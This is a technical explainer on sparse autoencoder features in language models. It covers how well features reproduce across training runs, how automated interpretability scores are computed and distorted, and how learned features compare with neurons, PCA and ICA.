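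The researchers also compared how matching features affected the predicted tokens. At first, these effects often looked different. For the Arabic features, the correlation between their effects on all possible next tokens was only 0.23. Two features for a journal abbreviation in citations had an activation correlation of 0.98, but their effects were negatively correlated. Both strongly promoted the full stop that comes next, and they disagreed about tokens that were already implausible. When the researchers weighted the effects by how strongly the feature was active and which token actually came next, similarity in activations and similarity in effects mostly agreed.

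This is better evidence than agreement between two dictionaries for one model, because it also rules out quirks of that model's starting weights as an explanation. Shared factors could still have caused errors, since both models had the same architecture and training text, and the researchers used the same dictionary method on both. Bricken and colleagues called it the most minimal version of universality one could hope for. They also pointed to some wider parallels. Their features for German and for titles in capitals were like those Riggs had found in Pythia's residual stream, and Anthropic had earlier found neurons for base64 and hexadecimal in models with a different activation function. They didn't measure how close these parallels were.

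Agreement between dictionaries suggests that the features aren't artefacts of dictionary learning, or at least that any artefacts arise consistently.

### A direction that recurred without making sense

The very rare features in Nanda's replication, about 60% of his dictionary, may be artefacts that recur across training runs. They shared an encoder direction, and the rare features from a run with a different random seed shared almost the same one. The average directions of the two groups had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

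By the "one way to be right" argument, this direction should have been one of the best-established features in the model, yet it remained unexplained, and the features that shared it contributed almost nothing to the reconstruction. One commenter suggested that these features were dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless feature to fire as rarely as possible, and if one direction is best for that, every useless feature will drift towards it, whatever the seed. Nanda found this fairly persuasive. He guessed that the direction was an artefact of the autoencoder's training that picked out some odd property of transformers. If so, it would be a real property of the activations but not a feature that the model uses.

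The effect also depended on the set-up. When he trained autoencoders on the MLP outputs of a two-layer model, he got few features of this kind.

Comparing dictionary directions would have exposed the problem, because the rare features' decoder directions varied widely. This check needs separate encoder and decoder weights. The September 2023 autoencoders tied these weights, so each feature has only one direction to compare.

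### How many features do two runs share?

The 2023 groups showed that some features recur, but they didn't systematically measure what share of a dictionary's features a second run would find again. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, using autoencoders that saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their random seed. They paired the features one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

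Two dictionaries of 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features. Dictionaries of 131,072 features for Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, shared 30%. The similarities had two peaks, as in June 2023. Even with nine Pythia dictionaries trained from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one appeared in none of the other eight. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a pragmatically useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

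These low figures come from TopK autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with the L1 penalty, the standard choice in 2023. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured the difference on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs had a match for it and unstable if at most 5% did. With about 60 features active per token, 81% of the L1 features were stable and 0.3% were unstable, compared with 52% and 10% for TopK. The L1 dictionaries reconstructed the activations less well, explaining 83% of the variance against 89% for TopK.

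This seems to favor the 2023 dictionaries, but another comparison found the opposite. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argued against pessimism about agreement between seeds and urged researchers to report agreement routinely. Their TopK dictionaries on Pythia-160M reached an average one-to-one cosine of about 0.80, with settings chosen to give the highest agreement. L1 dictionaries agreed less, partly because more of their features rarely fired. Gerasimov and colleagues used an extra loss term that revives dead features, which may explain the conflict. If so, agreement would have been high for a 2023 dictionary with few dead features and low for one with many, such as the September dictionaries for MLP layers.

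The amount of training data also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million activations from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model. For L1 autoencoders, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 28% with 5 million activations to 47% with 50 million. For a TopK variant, it rose from 2% to 29%. Reconstruction quality hardly changed over the same range. The September autoencoders were trained on between 5 and 50 million vectors, so many of their features might have changed with more data even if their reconstructions had not.

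Even these percentages may overstate the agreement, because the runs may have started from the same weights. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matching features have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be extremely unlikely otherwise. *Aligned Training* (2026) attributes the reported stability of archetypal autoencoders, a later design meant to make dictionaries more reproducible, to shared starting weights.

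Common features recur more reliably than rare ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK dictionaries, features that fired at most about twice in a million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 to their matches in another dictionary, while the most frequent features averaged 0.96. The rarest of Bricken and colleagues' typical features fired about as rarely as the low-similarity group, so a single dictionary provides the weakest evidence for these features.

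### More than one way to be right

Dictionaries can agree poorly with each other even when each is nearly correct. Song and colleagues gave autoencoders 160 hidden units for synthetic data with 80 true features. The dictionaries recovered the true features almost completely, with an average similarity of 0.95, but their similarity to each other was 0.77. Several units can closely match the same true feature, and each run fills its spare units differently. Conjecture's diagnostic depended on the same effect.

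A feature that only one run finds can also be intelligible. Paulo and Belrose describe one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to fragments inside longer words. Features found by more runs were easier to explain on average, but a significant number of those found by only one also had good explanations.

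Gerasimov and colleagues offer a reason why separate runs might split the same activations into different features. They built synthetic data in 32 dimensions, with 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 more confined to a single plane. Every run recovered the 80. The other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because a plane has just two dimensions, so a few directions in it can stand in for all 20, and those directions can be chosen in many ways. Each run found roughly the right plane but different directions within it. Similarly, the unstable features of GPT-2 rarely recurred individually, but together they occupied much the same region of the activation space in every run.

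This weakens the premise that there is only one correct description, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't prove all unstable features arise this way. It also means a researcher can't discard an unmatched feature as noise. The feature may be a dead unit, one the other run missed, or one of several equally good descriptions of something both runs found.

Stable features seem to reflect something about the trained model. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply. The architecture and autoencoder settings were the same, so they alone can't explain why the dictionaries agreed on the trained model. But a stable feature can be a blend of two things that usually occur together, and training with more seeds won't separate them.

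## How is an automated interpretability score computed, and what can distort it?

Agreement between dictionaries can show that a learned feature is reproducible, but not that anyone can understand it. To check that, someone has to read the text on which the feature fires. Riggs spent about two minutes on each feature, and at that rate a dictionary of 4,096 features would take more than three working weeks. From July 2023, Cunningham's group used language models for most of this reading, following a method that OpenAI had published in May. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They then tested each explanation by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's activations from it.

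### From text fragments to a correlation

Cunningham and colleagues applied the method to directions as well as neurons. For each feature, they did the following:

1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. Record the feature's activation on every token and rescale it to a whole number from 0 to 10.
2. Keep the 20 fragments with the strongest activations. Show 5 of them to GPT-4, with the activations, and ask for an explanation of when the feature fires.
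3. Give GPT-3.5 the explanation and 10 new fragments, without the activations. Five come from the strongest fragments and five are random. Ask it to predict the activation on every token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations over all 640 tokens. This is the score.

"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" used GPT-3.5 for the predictions because the method requires the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public API didn't provide these for GPT-4.

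A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relation. Predictions that are all half the real activations still score 1. The first five features in one of the group's dictionaries for Pythia-70M give an idea of typical values. A feature for the letter "W" and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one for parts of names 0.33 and one for legal terms 0.19. Another, which GPT-4 described as "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11.

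A feature can score low because its explanation is poor. In July, GPT-4 described one feature as responding to the dollar sign, and the feature scored 0.38. The feature also fired on "£" and "€", so "currency symbols" would probably have scored better. The score can also be low when the explanation is good, if the simulator (the model that predicts the activations) predicts them badly.

*Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes a more direct test than correlation. Bills and colleagues replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much the model's output changed. The score is 1 if the output stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than always using the neuron's average activation. Because this test took a lot of compute, Bills and colleagues mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable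 proxy. They also checked that people preferred the explanations with higher scores.

"Language models can explain neurons in language models" also searched for directions that score well. The search started from random directions in one layer, had GPT-4 explain each one, adjusted the direction to better fit the activations predicted from the explanation, and repeated the process. The resulting directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. A direction can score well in this search even if the model doesn't use it. Sparse autoencoders don't train on the score, so a high score for their features is more informative, but it still only shows that the features are easy to describe.

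### Credit for recognising the fragment

Top-and-random scoring, which mixes strongly activating text with random text, can give a high score to an explanation that misses most of the detail. Cunningham had this problem in July when he scored a dictionary for the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M. On the mixed text, the learned features scored no higher on average than the neuron basis, the individual dimensions of the residual stream. When he scored the two kinds of text separately, the learned features scored higher than the neuron basis on both.

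Some residual stream dimensions stay high throughout a fragment. A few, for example, were high throughout passages of mostly numbers. An explanation such as "numeric values, sequences, and lists" lets the simulator predict high activations for the whole passage and low ones elsewhere, but doesn't help it predict which tokens within the passage have the highest activations. Cunningham also picked the strongest fragments by their average activation, which favours such passages.

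Suppose the real activations are 9, 7, 8 and 10 in one fragment, and 0, 1, 0 and 1 in another. The simulator predicts 8 for every token of the first and 0 for every token of the second. The correlation is about 0.98, although the predictions capture none of the variation within either fragment. The same predictions would get no credit if they were scored on the first fragment alone.

Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gives a formula that separates the two kinds of success:

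$$r = r_b\sqrt{B\hat{B}} + r_w\sqrt{(1-B)(1-\hat{B})}$$

Here $r_b$ is the correlation between the real and predicted fragment averages, and $r_w$ is the correlation between the real and predicted activations after subtracting each fragment's average. $B$ is the share of the variance in the real activations that comes from differences between fragment averages, and $\hat{B}$ is the same share for the predictions. In the example, $B$ is 128/134, or about 0.96, and $\hat{B}$ is 1 because the predictions don't vary within a fragment, so the second term is zero and the whole score comes from the first.

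A feature that fires on single words gains much less from this. If the real activations were 0, 0, 10 and 0 in the first fragment and zero throughout the second, the same predictions would score only 0.38. Top-and-random scoring therefore favours directions that respond to whole passages over the many learned features that respond to particular tokens.

The "random" fragments also weren't fully random, because the feature's activation had to vary within them. A feature that is usually zero therefore had to fire somewhere in each fragment. This made the random fragments more likely to resemble the strongly activating ones in subject, and so harder to tell apart from them. Cunningham suspected that this lowered the top-and-random scores of features with a negative bias, which nearly all the learned features had.

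The same issue affects OpenAI's original scores. For 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons, Chen predicted the same activation for every token in the five strongest fragments and zero for all tokens in the rest, without using the explanation or the text. This gave an average correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. Predicting each fragment's true average activation for all of its tokens gave 0.288. GPT-4 may not have reached its score this way, but a score of that size is weak evidence that it could predict which tokens activate a neuron.

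### The limits of random text

Scoring only on random fragments avoids rewarding the simulator for distinguishing text that strongly activates the feature from ordinary text. Cunningham and colleagues agreed that this would be the better test with enough text, but 640 tokens is far too few. A feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has only about a 6% chance of firing anywhere in 640 random tokens. Requiring the feature to fire somewhere in each fragment avoids empty samples, but most of the activations will be weak.

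This matters because learned features are heavy-tailed: a few rare activations are much stronger than the rest. These strong activations have a large effect on the correlation over a big corpus, and the explanation tends to describe them best. A small random sample usually misses them, so it should underestimate the true correlation. Bills and colleagues had found much lower scores on random text alone than on top-and-random text. Cunningham and colleagues found the same, and reported random-only scores as a check but kept top-and-random scores for their main comparison.

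Both kinds of score also have the problem that GPT-4 writes the explanation from only the strongest fragments. If one of a polysemantic neuron's several meanings causes its strongest activations, GPT-4 may see only that meaning. Half of the scored fragments then come from the same strongly activating text, where the explanation works. In July 2024, EleutherAI found that explanations based only on the strongest examples were too narrow, and that sampling from the whole range of activations gave better ones.

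### Testing explanations on text chosen to break them

Ten fragments are also unlikely to contain text that would show an explanation to be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron that fires on "2000" but not on "2001", with an explanation that mentions both years. If one fragment in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of five random fragments. The explanation could easily get a perfect score despite being wrong about one of the two years.

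To look for such cases, the researchers took 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons with a score of at least 0.8. Scores this high were exceptional, since OpenAI's announcement of the same title acknowledged that the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fitted the explanation.

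On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fit its explanation, and the explanation covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired on text about Philadelphia. Across the 300 explanations, the correlation between the scores and the results of this test was −0.1, so a higher score didn't indicate a better explanation.

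The test counts any activation above zero, however weak, so an explanation that is right about strong activations can still do badly. The near-zero correlation is also less surprising because all 300 neurons had scores in a narrow range, between 0.8 and 1. Random pairings of explanations and neurons got nothing right, so the explanations did contain information about their neurons, but they were much less accurate than a score of 0.8 suggests.

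Huang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4's explanations could pick out the neurons that mattered for a task, such as predicting the year after a given one. They copied the values of the chosen neurons from one prompt into another and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. On most tasks, neurons chosen using the explanations did no better than neurons chosen at random. This may be partly because the model spreads each concept over many neurons, which is one reason to use sparse autoencoders.

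Some explanations are too vague to test properly. More than 30% of the explanations in OpenAI's set contain the phrase "related to". For example, it is unclear whether "mentions of pizza and related food items" includes pasta.

### Anthropic's version

Bricken and colleagues changed the method to test more than the strongest activations. They divided each feature's activations into intervals from weak to strong, and showed Claude 2 a total of 49 examples:

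- ten from the strongest interval and two from each of 12 others;
- five random ones;
- ten in which the tokens that most strongly activate the feature appear in other contexts.

The last group helps with features that depend on context. For a feature that fires on "the" in text about machine learning, the group would include "the" in other kinds of text, which should make Claude less likely to describe the feature as just "the word 'the'".

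Claude then predicted activations for 60 new examples of nine tokens each, or 540 predictions per feature. Thirty examples came from across the intervals, twenty showed the top tokens out of context, and ten were random. The September paper used more predictions, 640, but they covered only ten places in the text instead of 60. When Claude predicted the same value for every token, the correlation was undefined, and the researchers gave a score of zero.

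*Towards Monosemanticity* used Spearman correlation, which compares the ranks of the activations instead of their sizes, so a single huge activation can't dominate the result. This made little difference, because ordinary correlation gave almost identical distributions of scores. Using ranks also doesn't solve the fragment problem, since predicting 8 throughout some fragments and 0 throughout the others would still score 0.88. The wider range of examples probably mattered more, because weak activations and familiar tokens in the wrong context are hard to predict from a rough idea of the topic.

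Such a sample still contains far more activations than ordinary text does. To correct for this, Bricken and colleagues tried giving each token from a random example a weight of 1 and weighting each other token by how often activations of its strength occur. They call this importance scoring and consider it the principled correction. But their features fired so rarely that almost all the weight went to tokens on which the feature was inactive. Many features therefore scored very close to zero, while the neurons, which fire much more often, were less affected.

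A simplified case shows how much the correction can lower a score. Suppose a feature is either on or off and fires on one token in 10,000. The simulator finds every one of these tokens but also wrongly picks one in every 1,000 of the others. It is right about 99.9% of all tokens, yet the correlation is only 0.30, because there are ten false alarms for every correct detection. On five strongly activating fragments and five random ones, the same simulator would usually make no mistakes. The correlation of 0.30 measures how far to trust the explanation on ordinary text, while the score on the ten fragments measures whether the explanation can distinguish strong activations from none.

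Bricken and colleagues also tested the explanations against each feature's effect on the output. They gave Claude the explanation and 100 tokens, half of them strongly promoted by the feature and half random, and asked which ones would plausibly come next. Random guessing would get 50% right. This test doesn't depend on how the researchers sampled the activating text.

In their set-up, Claude sometimes failed to mark where its explanation began, which leaked all of its reasoning to the simulator, including specific words on which the feature fires. This happened for 13% of the features and 19% of the neurons. The scores were not significantly different in these cases, so the leak probably didn't affect the results much.

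### Cheaper scores and new shortcuts

Predicting every activation is slow, and EleutherAI estimated that earlier methods would cost about $200,000 for 1.5 million GPT-2 features. It proposed two simpler tests. In detection, a language model reads the explanation and decides which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens are the ones that activate the feature. With these tests, explaining and scoring all the features would cost about $1,300. The average of the two scores correlated at 0.61 with the older score. Detection has since become common. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes the version used in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

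These tests have some of the same weaknesses. EleutherAI noted that random passages rarely expose an explanation that is too broad. If a feature fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", the explanation "the word 'stop'" will pass nearly every test. EleutherAI also asked a model to use each explanation to write sentences that should activate the feature. For a significant fraction of the explanations, none of the sentences did. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) added an intervention-based test for features that are easier to describe by their effect on the output.

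Even with a fixed method, a single feature's score is very noisy. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored about 250 features of Pythia-160M repeatedly, each time with a different random draw of examples. The choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in the correlation-based scores, and a feature's score on one draw did not predict its score on the next. The ten highest-scoring features on two draws overlapped about as much as expected by chance. Rewording the explanation while keeping the examples fixed had much less effect.

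This may be partly because the features were about equally interpretable, leaving few real differences to detect, but it is still a reason to ignore small differences between individual features in the 2023 results. Averages over many features are more trustworthy because much of the noise cancels out, and van der Ben and colleagues found that average scores were fairly stable in most conditions. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that favours one kind of direction, such as the one Cunningham found in July.

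Using human raters instead of a language model doesn't remove the noise either. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) used three raters and 180 inputs per neuron, chosen to make the most of a limited budget, and the expected error in the correlation was still 20–25%.

Chen found a different problem in fuzzing scores on Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features. The site cuts its examples so that the strongest activation is nearly always on the middle token. Answering "yes" whenever the middle token is marked, without reading the explanation, would be right about 98% of the time, compared with 84% for the language models that did the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. The language models don't seem to have used this shortcut much, though only 16 items per model could have shown whether they did. Anthropic's nine-token examples may have had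 a similar layout, since its feature displays show four tokens on each side of a chosen one. But many of its examples were random or out of context, so the middle position would have been a less reliable clue.

Giving the simulator the explanation of a different feature is a simple check for all such shortcuts. Chen did this with 49 GPT-2 features on ordinary text cut at random points. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, scored 0.331 with the right explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 and 0.019. The simulators were therefore using the explanations, though the scores were modest. The September and October 2023 papers instead compared learned features with other directions. That comparison tests whether the features are easier to explain, but it doesn't measure how much of each score comes from the explanation.

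*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that features from transformers with random weights can score surprisingly well, so a good explanation may also tell us little about what the model has learned. Some newer methods therefore require an explanation to pass several tests. *From Input to Output* (2026) counts an interpretation as successful only if it covers at least 80% of the activating cases, rejects at least 80% of the near misses and passes separate tests of the feature's output and function.

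## Were learned features easier to explain than neurons and other directions?

An automated interpretability score means little by itself. The first five features in the September 2023 dictionary averaged 0.31, and it's hard to say whether that is good. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring of them, at 0.57, as responding to the number 5 and, more weakly, to personal names and some nouns, which doesn't sound monosemantic. Cunningham and colleagues therefore claimed that learned features are more interpretable than other directions in the same activations. The strength of this claim depends on which other directions they tried and whether the comparison was fair.

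### What each comparison rules out

A model already has neurons, so there would be little reason to train an autoencoder if individual neurons scored as well as learned features.

Random directions provide a baseline for the explanation scores. The texts that most strongly activate a random direction may happen to share a topic, and an explanation naming that topic will score above zero.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on until no dimensions are left. PCA's directions are also fitted to the data, so fitting alone can't be why learned features were easier to explain.

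Independent component analysis (ICA) is the closest alternative to a sparse autoencoder, because it also tends to find directions along which activations are usually near zero and occasionally large. It centres the activations, rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, and then rotates the axes until the values along each axis are as far from a normal distribution (a bell curve) as possible.

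A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, so a direction that mixes many features looks more normal than one that isolates a single feature. Kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are, is 3 for a normal distribution. A feature that is on for 1% of tokens, always with the same strength, has a kurtosis of 98. The sum of 100 such independent features has a kurtosis of about 4.

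Cunningham and colleagues found that directions with higher kurtosis, or with a longer tail on the positive side, got higher interpretability scores. The correlations were only about 0.15 to 0.24, but the group thought this relationship explained why ICA did best among the alternatives. ICA can't return more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can't recover a full set of features in superposition. If the autoencoder beat ICA, that would suggest that its sparsity penalty or its larger dictionary helps.

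### The results on Pythia-70M

Cunningham made the first comparison in July 2023, on the MLP activations at layer 1 of Pythia-70M. He scored between 40 and 150 directions for each method. The learned features scored higher than the neurons, the random directions, and the directions found by PCA and ICA. Neither PCA nor ICA scored higher than the neurons.

The first 30 or so of the 2,048 principal components were mostly easy to explain, but the later ones were no easier to explain than neurons. Cunningham scored the leading components, so these 30 would have made up at least a fifth of the PCA sample, although they are only 1.5% of the full set. PCA still scored lower than the learned features, even though this sampling favored it.

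For the September paper, the group compared 150 directions per method in the residual stream at each of the model's six layers, using dictionaries of 1,024 features. The learned features scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the gap shrank in later layers. They scored about the same as ICA in layer 4, the second to last, and hardly better than any of the alternatives in the last layer. When scored on random text alone, the learned features still did better, mainly in the early layers.

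Cunningham and colleagues suggested that the decline may occur because autoencoders work less well in later layers, or because the features there are harder for GPT-4 to explain. Late features may be more complex, and may be easiest to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 didn't see. For example, one last-layer feature promotes closing parentheses. The text before a closing parenthesis can be a date, an acronym or an ordinary phrase, so examples of text that activates the feature may not seem to have much in common.

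If the second reason is right, the test could have missed a real difference in the last layer. Later evidence gives that reason only limited support. EleutherAI's *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports that the scores of learned features in Google's Gemma 2 9B were lowest in the earliest layers and then stayed roughly constant, so late features don't seem to be hard to explain in general. But Gemma 2 9B is a much larger model, its autoencoders were newer, and the explainer saw 40 examples instead of 5, so the decline in Pythia-70M could still have come from the scoring.

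The September paper also compares single directions by hand. One learned feature fired almost only on apostrophes, and its weaker activations were mostly on other punctuation. The residual stream dimension that best represented apostrophes responded strongly to them, but it also responded less strongly to many other things. Someone who looked only at its strongest activations could have mistaken it for an apostrophe detector.

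### Did the threshold give learned features an advantage?

A learned feature has a bias as well as a direction. The bias is almost always negative, so weak readings become zero. Suppose a direction gives readings of 0.2, 0.1, 3 and 0.3 on four tokens. With a bias of −0.5, the feature's activations are 0, 0, 2.5 and 0. A neuron or principal component with the same readings would keep the small values, which may be noise that no explanation could predict. The learned features could have scored higher because of this threshold, even if their directions were no better.

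In July, Cunningham tested whether the bias explained the learned features' higher scores on the MLP layer. Without it, the learned features still scored clearly higher than neurons and random directions on the mix of strongly activating and random text. Adding a negative bias and a ReLU to the neurons and random directions raised their scores slightly, if at all. But on random text alone, the learned features were almost useless without a bias. The bias seems to matter a great deal for ordinary text, where most activations are weak, but it doesn't account for the lead on the mixed text.

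Cunningham and colleagues tried another control in September, this time for PCA and ICA. For each token, they kept only the K strongest components and set the rest to zero, choosing K to match the average number of active features in a 512-feature dictionary for the same layer. Sparsity of this kind explained at most a small fraction of the learned features' lead.

EleutherAI later made neuron activations sparse too, by keeping only the 32 or 256 most active neurons on each token. The table shows median accuracy on its fuzzing test, which uses marked tokens, and its detection test, which uses whole passages. Guessing would score about 0.5 on either.

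| What was explained | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Features with randomly assigned explanations | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Untrained TopK autoencoder | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 2 9B, about 16,000 learned features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B, about 131,000 learned features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
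| Llama 3.1 8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 262,000 learned features (MLP) | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, about 262,000 learned features (residual stream) | 0.81 | 0.83 |

Making the neurons sparser helped a little, but they were still much harder to explain than the learned features. On Llama, their explanations were barely better than randomly assigned ones. The untrained autoencoder also did badly, although it kept only the strongest of its random directions on each token, so sparsity alone doesn't make a direction easy to explain. These autoencoders were larger and more recent than the 2023 ones, so the table is better evidence for the method than for any particular 2023 dictionary.

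### Can nearly random directions score just as well?

Korznikov and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion with Gemma-2-2B, a smaller model in the same family. They trained autoencoders whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. A language model given explanations of these features told text that activated them from text that didn't with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for features from an ordinary autoencoder.

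This result is less surprising because the encoder was still trained. The encoder determines which text activates a feature, and the explanation describes that text. When the researchers instead froze the encoder at random values and trained only the thresholds and the decoder, about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. This second result fits better with the poor result for EleutherAI's untrained autoencoder.

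Directions restricted to a cosine of 0.8 with their random starting points could also have learned a good deal about their targets. If a starting direction $r$ and a target direction $f$ are perpendicular and both of length one, then $0.8r + 0.6f$ has a cosine of 0.8 with $r$, as required, and 0.6 with $f$. Two unrelated directions in this 2,304-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of only about 0.02.

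The experiment shows that a dictionary can get a high explanation score even if its decoder directions are quite far from the best ones, but not that random directions are as easy to explain as learned ones. The September 2023 autoencoders used the same directions for encoding and decoding, so their scores at least apply to the directions that rebuild the activations.

### How good were the PCA and ICA baselines?

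In September, the group ran PCA on as much data as the autoencoders, but used much less for ICA because it was slow. It fitted ICA to about 4 million activation vectors for the residual stream and 1 million for MLP layers, while it trained the autoencoders on 5 to 50 million, often with several passes. In July, Cunningham had fitted ICA to about 65,000 vectors, or roughly 32 for each of the MLP layer's 2,048 dimensions.

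The software was also slow. The group used the standard ICA routine in scikit-learn, a general machine learning library, which runs on an ordinary processor instead of a graphics card. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) cite this baseline as an example of why researchers have underestimated ICA. When they fitted ICA to a million unprocessed activations from each layer of GPT-2 Small, the fit converged in only 2 of 12 layers. They got acceptable fits in 10 layers by first scaling every activation to the same length and requiring only about 95% of a fit's components to converge.

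Liu and Han then tested the ICA components with sparse probing, in which a simple classifier must recognise a concept, such as a review's sentiment, from a few features. ICA did about as well as publicly released sparse autoencoders and consistently better than PCA. They also inspected components by hand and found readable ones for phrase templates, local syntax and different senses of a word.

Sparse probing measures whether a few features encode a concept, so ICA's good result doesn't mean that it would have matched the autoencoders' explanation scores in 2023. But ICA had already matched them in layer 4 with less data and a basic implementation, and a better implementation might have matched them in other layers too. The autoencoders' September lead over ICA is therefore weaker evidence than their lead over neurons or random directions. Liu and Han recommend ICA as a low-compute first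 look at a model, but still see a use for sparse autoencoders when researchers want a large, detailed dictionary.

### From a tie to a lead in the residual stream

In July, the learned features had only tied with the individual dimensions of the residual stream on the mixed text. By September, they were ahead on it. Several things had changed:

- The July dictionaries were the first the group had tested in this way, and Cunningham thought their training was probably suboptimal. The September dictionaries had ten passes through their data.
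- In September, the group set negative readings to zero for individual dimensions and random directions. Cunningham's July write-up mentions no such step.
- In July, he chose the strongest fragments by their average activation, which favoured dimensions that stay high throughout a passage. The September paper says only that it took the fragments with the top activation scores.

Better training could explain part of the change. In July, learned features with a near-identical match in another dictionary scored higher than the rest, so dictionaries in which more features had converged might have scored higher overall. Cunningham pointed out that the matched features might also have scored higher because they tended to be common and simple, such as features for the word "a" or for the word "as" in comparisons.

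The baseline results seem to have changed too. In July, individual residual stream dimensions scored well above random directions, but in September Cunningham and colleagues found them no more interpretable than random ones. Changes in how the group treated negative readings or chose fragments might explain the difference, but the group didn't test these changes one at a time. Better autoencoders can't explain it, because neither the dimensions nor the random directions depend on an autoencoder.

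The size of the September lead on mixed text could therefore depend partly on details of the scoring. The lead on random text is more robust to these details, because the learned features were ahead there both times.

### Small dictionaries scored just as well

Cunningham and colleagues also varied the size of the dictionary, from half the number of residual stream dimensions to several times that number. The average interpretability score stayed about the same. This is convenient for anyone who wants to use the features, but it weakens the argument that interpretable features are evidence of superposition.

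Suppose a 512-dimensional residual stream contained only 400 features, all at right angles to each other but not lined up with the coordinate axes. There would be no superposition, because 400 directions fit into 512 dimensions without overlapping. Each coordinate would still mix many features and look polysemantic. A sparse autoencoder that found the 400 directions would easily beat the individual dimensions, random directions and probably PCA. One would therefore expect a dictionary of 256 features to outscore the neuron basis in this case as well as with superposition.

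The comparison with ICA might have helped to separate the two cases. If the features were only rotated, and roughly independent, ICA should find them too. The learned features scored higher than ICA's directions in early layers, which is some evidence against that explanation, but only to the extent that the ICA baseline is reliable.

A better argument for superposition combines the scores with a count of active features. In the residual stream, the group could train dictionaries with at least four times as many features as the layer had dimensions before some features became inactive. That is about 2,048 features for 512 dimensions, each active more than 10 times in 10 million tokens. Larger dictionaries also reconstructed the activations more accurately. If their features are just as interpretable on average, larger dictionaries explain more of the layer's activations.

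But an autoencoder can also produce many interpretable features by learning combinations of a smaller number. Bricken and colleagues found over a hundred features in one dictionary that mainly responded to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics or mathematics. Suppose a model has 20 directions for common words and 20 for subjects. These 40 directions could all be perpendicular and still give 400 pairs of a word and a subject. An autoencoder with enough hidden units could learn a separate feature for each pair, because using one feature instead of two lowers the L1 penalty. All 400 features would be easy to explain, even though the model has only 40 directions.

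Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility and thought that the model probably does represent some of the combinations separately. A dedicated feature for "the" in physics gives a more precise prediction than adding a general prediction for what follows "the" to a general prediction for physics text. This argument is reasonable, but it is based on what the model would gain from separate features, and explanation scores can't show whether the model has them.

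### Anthropic's blinded rating

Bricken and colleagues compared their features with neurons, but not with PCA, ICA or random directions. They used human judgment, which they trusted more than any metric. Adam Jermyn, a co-author, scored 412 activation ranges from 162 features and neurons without being told which were which.

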